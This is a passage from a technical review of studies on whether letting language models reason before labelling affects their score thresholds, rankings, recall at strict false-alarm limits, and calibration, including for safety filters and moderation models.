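*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) tested how the loss of detail affects a company that wants to send doubtful items to people. A classifier had sorted Russian customer-support requests into about 250 categories, and a language model judged whether each request was in the right category. Experts had labelled 18,000 such cases. When the model's probability for its answer fell below a threshold, the case went to a human annotator.

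Tsymbalov got a score after reasoning by having Qwen2.5-32B write its reasoning, removing the final answer, and reading the probability of "yes" or "no" as the next word. The thresholds came from separate data.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Cases labelled | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no threshold | 100% | 79.8% | 0.73 |
| Direct, with thresholds | 54% | 85.3% | 0.83 |
| After reasoning, no threshold | 100% | 79.7% | 0.75 |
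| After reasoning, with thresholds | 47% | 76.5% | 0.76 |

Reasoning gave a slightly better macro-F1 when the model had to label every case. With thresholds, the direct scores were far more useful. After reasoning, the thresholds discarded 53% of the cases and raised macro-F1 by about 0.01, while accuracy fell. They mostly traded one kind of error for another. The model caught more of the classifier's mistakes (82%, up from 62%) but accepted fewer of the classifier's correct labels (73%, down from 87%). With direct scores, the share of mistakes caught rose from 56% to 86%, while the share of correct labels accepted fell only from 88% to 85%.

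Tsymbalov's explanation is that reasoning moves the scores of uncertain cases toward 0 or 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. But the direct scores already peaked at both ends, so the difference is one of degree. The two thresholded rows also cover different cases, and the study tested reasoning followed by a threshold on only one model.

Ordinary models can need unusual decision thresholds even when they answer without reasoning. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a fact-checked claim was relevant to a social media post. The 16,000 post-claim pairs covered 20 languages, and annotators had marked 16% of the pairs as relevant. For each model and each of three prompts without reasoning, they chose the threshold that maximized Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive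 rate.

If the scores were calibrated, the threshold that maximizes this index would equal the share of positive items, so all 21 fitted thresholds should have been near 0.16. They ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, and nine were within 0.10 of 0 or 1. The fitted threshold rounded to 1.00 for Mistral Large when it was given a description of the task, and to 0.00 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral gave very high scores to many irrelevant claims, while Qwen gave very low scores to many relevant ones.

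Moving the threshold raised Mistral's macro-F1 with that prompt to 0.84, compared with 0.74 for pairs in one language and 0.71 for pairs in two languages when the model simply answered. Qwen2.5 7B got worse, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.80 and 0.74. A threshold fitted with Youden's index doesn't necessarily give a high macro-F1, because the index gives recall on the rare relevant pairs as much weight as recall on the common irrelevant ones.

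Vykopal and colleagues did not fit thresholds to the runs with prompted reasoning, because the answer could appear anywhere in the text. Their results therefore can't show whether reasoning would have made the thresholds more extreme. But thresholds near 0 or 1 occurred even without prompted reasoning, so finding one in a reasoning model would not prove that reasoning caused it. The grading and threshold results described so far all come from models without reasoning training.

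### What happens after training on traces

Search engines provide a closer test. After a first search, a model called a reranker judges whether each passage answers the query, and the engine sorts the passages by the probability the reranker assigns to "true". This is a yes/no labelling task in which the order of the scores matters as much as the labels.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained pairs of rerankers on the same 386,000 examples, starting both models in each pair from the same Qwen2.5 base model (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). One model learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces and labels, and the other from the labels alone. These pairs are more closely matched than a distilled model and its non-reasoning counterpart.

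One query was about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mostly compared jammed fingers with broken ones but mentioned a splint. The direct 7B model scored the passage 0.374. The reasoning model wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant", counted that as relevant, and scored the passage 0.999.

The same thing happened on a larger scale. On one set of web searches, the direct model put 11.4% of its scores between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% above 0.9. The reasoning model put almost none in that middle range and 29.0% above 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning model had lower precision than the direct model on all five sets of web searches and higher recall on four. It called more passages relevant, as in the "shifted" column, and its scores were also extreme.

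A higher threshold would recover some of that precision, but the order of the passages had changed too. Jedidi and colleagues measured this order with NDCG, a score out of 100 that doesn't depend on any threshold and is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top.

| 7B reranker | Web searches | Searches that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained on traces, one trace | 57.4 | 27.8 |
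| Trained on traces, average of eight | 59.2 | 30.7 |
| Trained on traces, reasoning skipped | 58.8 | 30.8 |

Averaging eight traces moved about 20% of the scores back into the middle range. It reversed nearly all of the loss in ranking quality on searches that need reasoning, but only about a third of the loss on web searches. So relying on one trace, as in the worked example, causes part of the loss, and the rest must have another cause.

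The model trained on reasoning traces ranked passages better when it skipped reasoning than when it generated one trace, but skipping reasoning made it less accurate on web searches at a threshold of 0.5. Someone comparing only label accuracy at that threshold would have chosen the mode that ranked passages worse.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models of up to 32 billion parameters and tried to close it in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion. Reinforcement learning on correct labels brought the reasoning models' accuracy up to that of the direct models in eight of nine comparisons, but their rankings were still worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Training on five grades of relevance instead of two improved most of the reasoning models, but they remained 2 to 11 points behind direct models trained on the same grades for web searches.

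Their most direct evidence comes from a Qwen3-8B model trained to write its label, then a reasoning trace, then the label again. The two labels were the same, so any difference between the rankings came from the scores behind them. On one set of web searches, ranking by the scores read before the trace gave an NDCG of 72.7, and ranking by the scores read after it gave 68.2. On searches that need reasoning, NDCG was 22.0 with the scores from before the trace and 19.5 with those from after it.

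Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that fine differences in relevance are lost when the judgement goes through a reasoning trace, because text is too coarse to carry them. The coarseness of text can't be a strict limit, because the model can still read the query and the passage when it gives the second label. More likely, the model learns to copy the trace's conclusion and makes little further use of the passage. The researchers leave open whether a different design could avoid the loss.

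These results come from rerankers fine-tuned on large labelled sets, and sorting search results depends unusually heavily on the order of the top scores. Before fine-tuning, reasoning sometimes improved the ranking. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 11.1 to 15.3 on the searches that need reasoning. Reasoning may therefore worsen the order of an annotator's scores, but it does not always do so.

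### Other ways to recover a usable score

If the final score is too extreme, an earlier one can be used. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that reasoning models' final probabilities can be almost all at the limit. It therefore interrupted the traces of Gemini 3 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at 95% of their length on two question-answering benchmarks, asked for the current answer, and calibrated that answer's probability. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains a small linear model to estimate a reasoning judge's chance of being right from the judge's internal activations. This avoids sampling many traces but requires access to the model's internals. Users of OpenAI's GPT-6 models can't even get token probabilities while reasoning is on, so they have to rely on repeated runs or stated confidence.

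*System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) found that better calibration did not make up for a worse ranking in models of up to 9 billion parameters, though it did help at 27 billion, where the rankings were equally good. Rewording the question also made one decision model's calibration worse, raising the average gap between its scores and observed frequencies from 0.075 to 0.224. A threshold fitted under one guideline may therefore fail when the guideline changes, or when positive items become more or less common.

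### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fitted separate thresholds to a reasoning-trained model and its non-reasoning twin on the same labelled sample, then compared them on new items, for tasks such as sentiment, topic or hate speech. That comparison would show whether the reasoning-trained model needs its own threshold for ordinary labelling. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* used a threshold of 0.5 in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes, as did Jedidi and colleagues when they measured precision and recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) comes closest because it compares thinking on and off at equal false positive rates, but it covers only detecting unsafe content and hallucinations.

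Tsymbalov fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 8,000 reasoning traces from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 that had led to correct labels, then had it answer directly, with a fitted threshold. It labelled 63% of cases with a macro-F1 of 0.84, compared with 59% and 0.81 before the training. Learning from traces may thus improve the scores a model gives when it answers directly. But the traces came from the same labelling task, so the gain could equally reflect practice on that company's categories.

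## What happens when false alarms must be rare?

Some jobs require fewer false alarms than a default threshold produces. Suppose a chatbot service screens a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. A false positive rate of 15% would block 148,500 harmless messages. Even a rate of 1% would block 9,900, almost as many as the harmful ones. Operators of such filters often set a limit on false positives, then measure how much harmful content the filter catches within that limit.

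In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple measured models' recall at a 1% false positive rate, with and without thinking. They used nine test sets for safety, where the model decides whether a request or a reply is unsafe, and six for hallucination detection, where it decides whether a given passage supports an answer. A false alarm in hallucination detection means flagging a faithful answer.

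They tested three groups of models. Five ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models reasoned only when prompted. Three reasoning-trained models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) reason by default, so they switched thinking off by starting each reply with an empty pair of thinking tags. The third group was made up of models fine-tuned for one of the tasks: a Llama 3 8B that they trained on about 128,000 safety examples with traces, and two existing Lynx hallucination detectors.

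To get a token score, the researchers added the opening of a label field to the prompt or the finished trace and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. They then rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1.

The table gives percentages, first with thinking off and then with thinking on.

| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% false positives | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% false positives |
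|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.6 | 58.0 → 55.4 | 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 | 67.2 → 73.1 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 46.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 78.8 → 80.3 | 46.1 → 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 |
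| K2-Think | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 |
| Distilled R1 32B | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | | |
| Lynx 8B | | | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 |
| Lynx 70B | | | 76.4 → 86.5 | 55.9 → 52.7 |

Thinking raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 comparisons but lowered recall at 1% false positives in all 19. The contrast was clearest in the fine-tuned safety model. With thinking on and the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When false positives were limited to 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items with thinking on and 40.0% with thinking off. In the million-message example, thinking would reduce the number of harmful messages caught from 4,000 to 1,380, with the same 9,900 false alarms. At a 5% limit, the model caught 46.0% with thinking on and 62.6% with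 thinking off.

QwQ-32B's recall with thinking depended heavily on the prompt. It was 16.8% when the researchers also asked the model to state its confidence and 8.1% when they didn't, while its recall without thinking barely changed (30.6% and 31.7%). A thinking model's published recall at a strict false-alarm limit is therefore a poor guide to its recall with a different prompt.

Qwen2.5 32B is the non-reasoning counterpart of the distilled R1 model. With thinking on, the distilled model had lower recall than Qwen2.5 32B on both safety (22.3% against 36.1%) and hallucination (35.0% against 51.0%). With thinking off, it did slightly better than Qwen2.5 32B. Writing a reasoning trace before the label therefore seems to cause the drop in recall, which users can avoid by turning thinking off.

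### How accuracy can rise while recall falls

In an invented example, a model labels 900 harmless and 100 harmful posts with and without thinking. With thinking, it catches 88 harmful posts, wrongly flags 45 harmless ones, and gives all 133 a score of 0.99. Without thinking, it makes more mistakes at the default threshold, but its scores are more spread out.

| Mode and threshold | Hits | False alarms | False positive rate | Accuracy |
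|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, 0.5 | 88 | 45 | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Thinking, 0.9 | 88 | 45 | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Thinking, above 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90.0% |
| Direct, 0.5 | 80 | 72 | 8.0% | 90.8% |
| Direct, 0.9 | 45 | 9 | 1.0% | 93.6% |

A 1% limit allows nine false alarms. In direct mode, raising the threshold to 0.9 removes 63 of the 72 false alarms and keeps 45 hits. With thinking, no threshold gives a useful result, because any threshold up to 0.99 keeps all 45 false alarms and any higher one also removes every hit. Keeping a random fifth of the 133 posts flagged with thinking would yield only about 18 hits for nine false alarms.

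Much of thinking mode's accuracy advantage over direct mode also depends on the 0.5 threshold. The gap is 3.5 points at that threshold, but only 0.7 points when direct mode uses a threshold of 0.9.

Pushing scores toward 0 or 1 does not change the order of the items, and real scores are rarely all tied, so extreme scores alone do not explain the measured losses. Thinking must have moved more harmless items to the very top of the list or created ties there.

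On safety, thinking usually made the ranking worse throughout the list. For the fine-tuned model, the chance that a random unsafe item outscored a random safe one fell from 88.4% to 85.5%, and seven of the nine models had a similar loss. On hallucination, the equivalent chance rose for seven of ten models, so the ranking got worse mostly among the highest-scored items. When the false-alarm limit was 15% instead of 1%, eight of the ten had higher recall with thinking.

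### Where confident false alarms come from

With thinking on, the fine-tuned safety model gave most items a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it got wrong. With thinking off, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its scores on the items it got wrong were less extreme.

To find out when the certainty appeared, Chegini and colleagues stopped traces after each token and measured the label probabilities. In one example, Llama 3 8B judged a request for a one-minute YouTube script about making money with AI tools. The probability of "Unsafe" began at 9% and was near zero after a sentence that called the project potentially educational. It climbed once the trace mentioned viewers who might be vulnerable to scams, and ended at 99%. For the message "Hey, I have a query", the probability rose from near zero to 99% during speculation in the trace that a harmful request might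 follow.

Averaged over all false alarms, the probability of the wrong label rose steadily along the trace. It had to end high because the average includes only items that ended as false alarms. Thinking looks better when every verdict is counted. Without it, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 of 8,474 safe items. Thinking cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, which cut the false positive rate from 12.9% to 5.3%. But recall also fell, from 69.5% to 52.3%, and this lowered accuracy. The researchers nevertheless present these counts as an illustration of how reasoning improves accuracy.

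Thinking can thus remove far more false alarms than it creates and still do worse at a strict limit, because the false alarms that remain score as high as the true hits. Errors in the reference labels may add to the problem. If a model confidently flags a harmful item that the experts missed, the flag counts as a false alarm, and a few such items matter at a 1% limit. The printed examples are plainly the model's own mistakes, but a human check of the highest-scoring false alarms would show how typical those examples are.

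One-sided reasoning explains only a small part of the loss. The published version of *Reasoning's Razor*, from March 2026, adds a test in which Llama 3 8B listed reasons for both labels before choosing. On one safety set, recall at the 1% false-alarm limit was 44.0% without thinking, 15.9% with ordinary thinking and about 21% with both sides argued, whichever side came first. The published version also repeats the main comparison, and thinking lowered recall on all three test sets whether the labels were in capitals or lower case.

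### When thinking helps at a strict limit

On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, thinking raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the low number of false alarms to begin with. At the default threshold, the thinking model caught 92.0% of hallucinated answers and flagged only 2.4% of faithful ones. If the set has 500 faithful answers, which fits the published percentages, a stricter threshold had to remove only seven of 12 false alarms to reach 1%. On PubMedQA, another medical set, the thinking model flagged 27.6% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so the stricter threshold had to remove 96% of the false alarms. There, thinking lowered recall at 1% false positives from 54.0% to 23.6%.

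Recall on CovidQA also rose for K2-Think (from 44.0% to 79.6%) and the distilled R1 model (from 36.2% to 79.4%). But a low default false-alarm rate did not guarantee a gain. With thinking on, Lynx 8B flagged 4.2% of CovidQA's faithful answers, and its recall fell from 68.8% to 57.4%. On HaluEval, the largest hallucination set, QwQ-32B flagged 5.9% of faithful answers, and its recall fell from 66.2% to 45.9%. For recall to rise, the default rate probably has to be close to the limit already, or the remaining false alarms have to score lower than most hits.

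On FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, thinking raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%, but raised its recall at a 1% false-alarm limit only from 10.2% to 15.8%. At a 5% limit, recall rose from 19.0% to 53.4%. On such a task, thinking would mostly benefit users who can accept a few more false alarms.

### Three attempted remedies

The most successful remedy was to average the model's scores from both modes. The table gives recall at 1% false positives.

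| Model and task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 51.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Distilled R1 32B, hallucination | 51.3 | 35.0 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3 1B, safety | 21.7 | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, safety | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, safety | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |

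Averaging works well on hallucination because the thinking score decides the label and the direct score ranks the flagged items. If the thinking score is always near 0 or 1, the average is above 0.5 for items that the thinking mode flags and below 0.5 for the others. This also explains why the average was almost exactly as accurate as thinking alone (86.0% against 85.8% for QwQ-32B, and 85.0% for both with the distilled model). On safety, averaging added at most 1.3 points to the direct mode's recall and lowered it for the smallest and largest models, so a user with a safety task would gain little from generating the reasoning trace.

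The second remedy was to tell the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain, from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, asking for 90% certainty raised recall at the false-alarm limit from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with thinking and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. A higher threshold could not have raised recall this way, so the instruction presumably changed the reasoning traces. Direct answers gained less but still had higher recall overall.

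The third comparison was between token scores and stated confidence, using the QwQ-32B prompt that asked for a figure from 0 to 100.

| QwQ-32B, recall at 1% false positives | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

With stated confidence as the score, models found no true positives within the false-alarm limit on five of the nine safety sets with thinking off and on four with thinking on. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly, with average correlations above 0.8, but models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, which creates ties among the highest scores.

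Chegini and colleagues conclude that token scores are substantially better than stated confidence. Their results support this for direct answers, but with thinking on, the difference was only 1.3 points, and stated confidence did better on several sets. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence caught 29.0% of unsafe items, against 6.7% for the token score. Users who cannot get token probabilities from a reasoning model may therefore lose little by asking it to state its confidence as a number, although both options did much worse than the token score of a direct answer.

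### Safety filters tested in 2026

Two newer studies compared filters that reason with filters trained without reasoning traces. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, first tested whether traces improve ordinary accuracy. The study trained two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. One learned to write a trace and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. The traces did not improve the average F1 score, which was 81.35 with them and 81.42 without.

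Na compared a reasoning filter with LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model that reads the whole text at once and generates no text. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. Those figures are close to the 40.0% and 13.8% from Apple's fine-tuned Llama, but LeanGuard differs from the reasoning filter in architecture and initial training. A better test would have been to measure recall at the same 1% limit for the Llama version trained only on labels, because it differs from the reasoning version only in being trained without the traces.

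A second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), covers conversations with images. A 3-billion-parameter reasoning filter put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept about a tenth of its recall at the 1% false-alarm limit. The models used a number format with two or three significant digits, so rounding may have caused some of the ties. ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter filter that gives only a score, was slightly better at detecting harmful replies (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) and about 150 times faster. The reasoning filter was better at detecting harmful requests (78.7 against 75.9), mainly when they contained images.

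ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a reply after every sentence while the chatbot is writing it. Used this way, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies early, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. Repeated checks make a strict limit on false alarms harder to meet. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply of 20 sentences would have an 18% chance of being interrupted. Checks on the same reply are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but an operator still has to set the limit for the whole reply, not each check.

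### Would averaging several traces help?

Chegini and colleagues averaged one thinking score with one direct score but did not average several traces. Averaging eight traces recovered part of the lost ranking quality in the search rerankers described earlier, so it is worth testing under a strict false-alarm limit.

Na's results suggest that extra traces would often give the same verdict as the first. In the text study, a majority vote over several traces changed only 5.08% of verdicts. In the image study, two traces for the same item gave different verdicts 2.5% of the time for text items and 7.8% of the time for image items. Na also found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations was about as confident early in the trace as at the end, and concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the model writes the reasoning. Apple's curves rose sharply, but they covered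 only false alarms. Na's and Apple's findings could both hold if most verdicts are fixed early and the traces that end in false alarms are exceptions.

Averaging could still help at the 1% limit even if the overall disagreement rate is low. In the invented example, 5% of 1,000 posts is 50 posts, which could include all 45 false alarms. If verdicts were unstable for those 45 but not for the 88 hits, averaging would separate the false alarms from the hits almost completely. Neither of Na's studies reports the disagreement rate for false alarms alone, which would show whether averaging could help in this way.

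How the verdicts are averaged also matters. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a judge that decided eight times whether each of 910 attempts at a web task had succeeded. A majority vote did not help, because the judge was biased toward "success", but adjusting the share of "success" verdicts for that bias did. A moderator would similarly need to use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score and fit a threshold to it. With eight traces, that score has only nine possible values, so ties at the top could still be a problem unless the moderator averages the token scores instead.

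### Moderation models that reason

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open reasoning models for moderation, with 120 and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, while these models take the written policy as input along with each item and reason about how it applies. A forum could therefore change its rules on discussing cheating in games without training a new model.

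OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests whether the models label an item correctly under several policies at once. The larger model got every label right on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general reasoning model it is built on. On ToxicChat, its F1 score was 79.3, compared with 76.7 for gpt-oss-120b. These results show that training a reasoning model for moderation helps, but they cannot show whether reasoning itself helps, because every model tested reasons. The report also doesn't give recall at a fixed false positive rate.

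OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than these models. The case for a reasoning moderator is therefore strongest when a policy is new or changes often, because few labelled examples exist to train on. Having so few labels also makes it hard to limit false alarms to 1% accurately, since at that rate a sample of 100 harmless items would contain only one false alarm on average.

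OpenAI internally uses a related model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning to match experts' judgements. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

Using two stages could also reduce false alarms. Suppose a first classifier passes 98 of the 100 harmful posts in the invented example, and 180 of the 900 harmless ones, to the thinking model. If the two models' errors were independent, the thinking model would flag nine of those harmless posts (5%) and about 86 of the harmful ones (88%). The system would meet the 1% limit with a recall of 86%, although the thinking model could not meet it alone. In practice, the thinking model is more likely to flag a harmless post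 if the first classifier also flagged it, so the real result would be worse. Neither of OpenAI's documents gives a false positive rate for the combined system.

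## Do reasoning models show when a label is uncertain or disputed?

A label may need a second look because the annotator may have made a mistake or because competent people may disagree about the item. An annotator who doesn't recognise an old slur may be unsure about a post that every expert would call hateful, which makes the label uncertain but not disputed. Five experts may split three to two on another post, and an annotator can be nearly sure that the majority will call it hateful without realising that the other two disagree.

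A model can show that a label may be wrong by stating its confidence in the label, and that a label is disputed by estimating the share of people who would choose it. Reasoning models do fairly well at stating their confidence in question-answering tests, but their record at estimating how many people would choose a label is mixed.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

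| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 65% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.10 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

An annotator that gave the same labels but always stated 70% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, because 70 of the 100 labels are correct. But its confidence would be useless for choosing which labels to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.64 in the example and 0.50 for the annotator that always states 70%.

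### Stated confidence in question answering

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning-trained models with ordinary counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two of short factual questions and four of hard multiple-choice questions. Every model had to reason about the question and then about its confidence, before picking one of ten confidence ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Because the ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning, the study compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning.

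The reasoning-trained models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, which suggests a copying error. Without those two, the count is 21 of 24. The next table gives the other four models' results on the factual questions.

| Ordinary → reasoning-trained | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
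|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → distilled R1 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

All four reasoning-trained models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA, so better answers do not explain the gain. Outside the GLM pair, AUROC rose by less than 0.04, so most of the improvement came from less inflated confidence. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence ranges, while the distilled R1 model spread its confidence more widely but rarely went below 55%. A user with a labelled sample could correct much of Qwen2.5's inflation by rescaling its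 confidence scores.

Yoon and colleagues stopped the traces early and asked the models for an answer and a confidence range, to see where the better calibration came from. The reasoning-trained models' calibration improved steadily with more of the trace, while that of the non-reasoning models did not and sometimes got worse. They then had GPT-4.1 edit the distilled R1 model's traces before the model stated its confidence.

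| Trace given to distilled R1 32B | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the trace left calibration about as poor as having no trace. Yoon and colleagues conclude that calibration improves because the model explores alternatives. But this edit also removed the evidence against the final answer, and any reader might become overconfident after seeing only the argument for it.

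Ordinary models could get a similar benefit without reasoning training. Given three examples of the distilled model's traces, GLM-4 matched GLM-Z1's calibration error on TriviaQA (0.029) and had a lower error than GLM-Z1 on NonambigQA (0.126). The gains for Qwen2.5 and EXAONE were smaller.

A model's confidence scores can have low calibration error and high AUROC without depending on the answer it gave. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated an estimator whose scores reflected only how easy the question was. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. In tests on 11 language models, most methods of estimating confidence gave similar scores to answers with the same meaning but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

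### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because Mei and colleagues did not test the models' non-reasoning counterparts, which could be even more overconfident.

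They also varied the amount of reasoning, but only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They write in their abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, yet average calibration over the five benchmarks improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did.

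The clearest sign of harm is that calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude on questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its mistakes. This test doesn't measure whether o3-mini also became more confident in its correct answers, which would have been an improvement.

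The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues found that cutting a model's reasoning short harms calibration, but forcing it to continue after it would have stopped does not reliably help. More reasoning seems to help when it corrects answers, but may only add confidence when the model lacks the relevant fact.

Mei and colleagues gave each finished trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating its confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse for Claude.

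### From answering questions to labelling texts

These results may not carry over to labelling, because reasoning helps less in recalling relevant evidence about a label than about a factual question. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the model's confidence in the answer "Cleisthenes" rose when the trace included the fact that he had also created the Council of 500, and fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer. There are few such facts to recall about a sarcastic tweet, and reasoning alone cannot reveal a dataset's conventions.

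The reference answers also differ. When only a narrow majority of annotators chose the reference label, calibration error still counts a defensible minority label as a mistake.

In 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki measured the stated confidence of 19 language models on 15 social science labelling tasks. The table shows six of these models, and each column gives the median across the tasks.

| Model | Calibration error | Items with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
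|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning off | 0.192 | 16% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

Some current models can give useful confidence estimates for their labels, but the study did not test any model both with and without reasoning. Kimi with reasoning off was better calibrated than the Google and OpenAI models in the table were at low reasoning effort, so calibration may depend more on a model's developer than on whether the model reasons.

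Good calibration on one labelling task is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. Jev, a commercial decision model that returns a confidence score with each label, was well calibrated on dialect features. On empathy in peer-support conversations, it reported at least 90% confidence for 78% of items, but only 38% of those labels were correct. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small labelled sample for each concept.

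### Predicting how people will split

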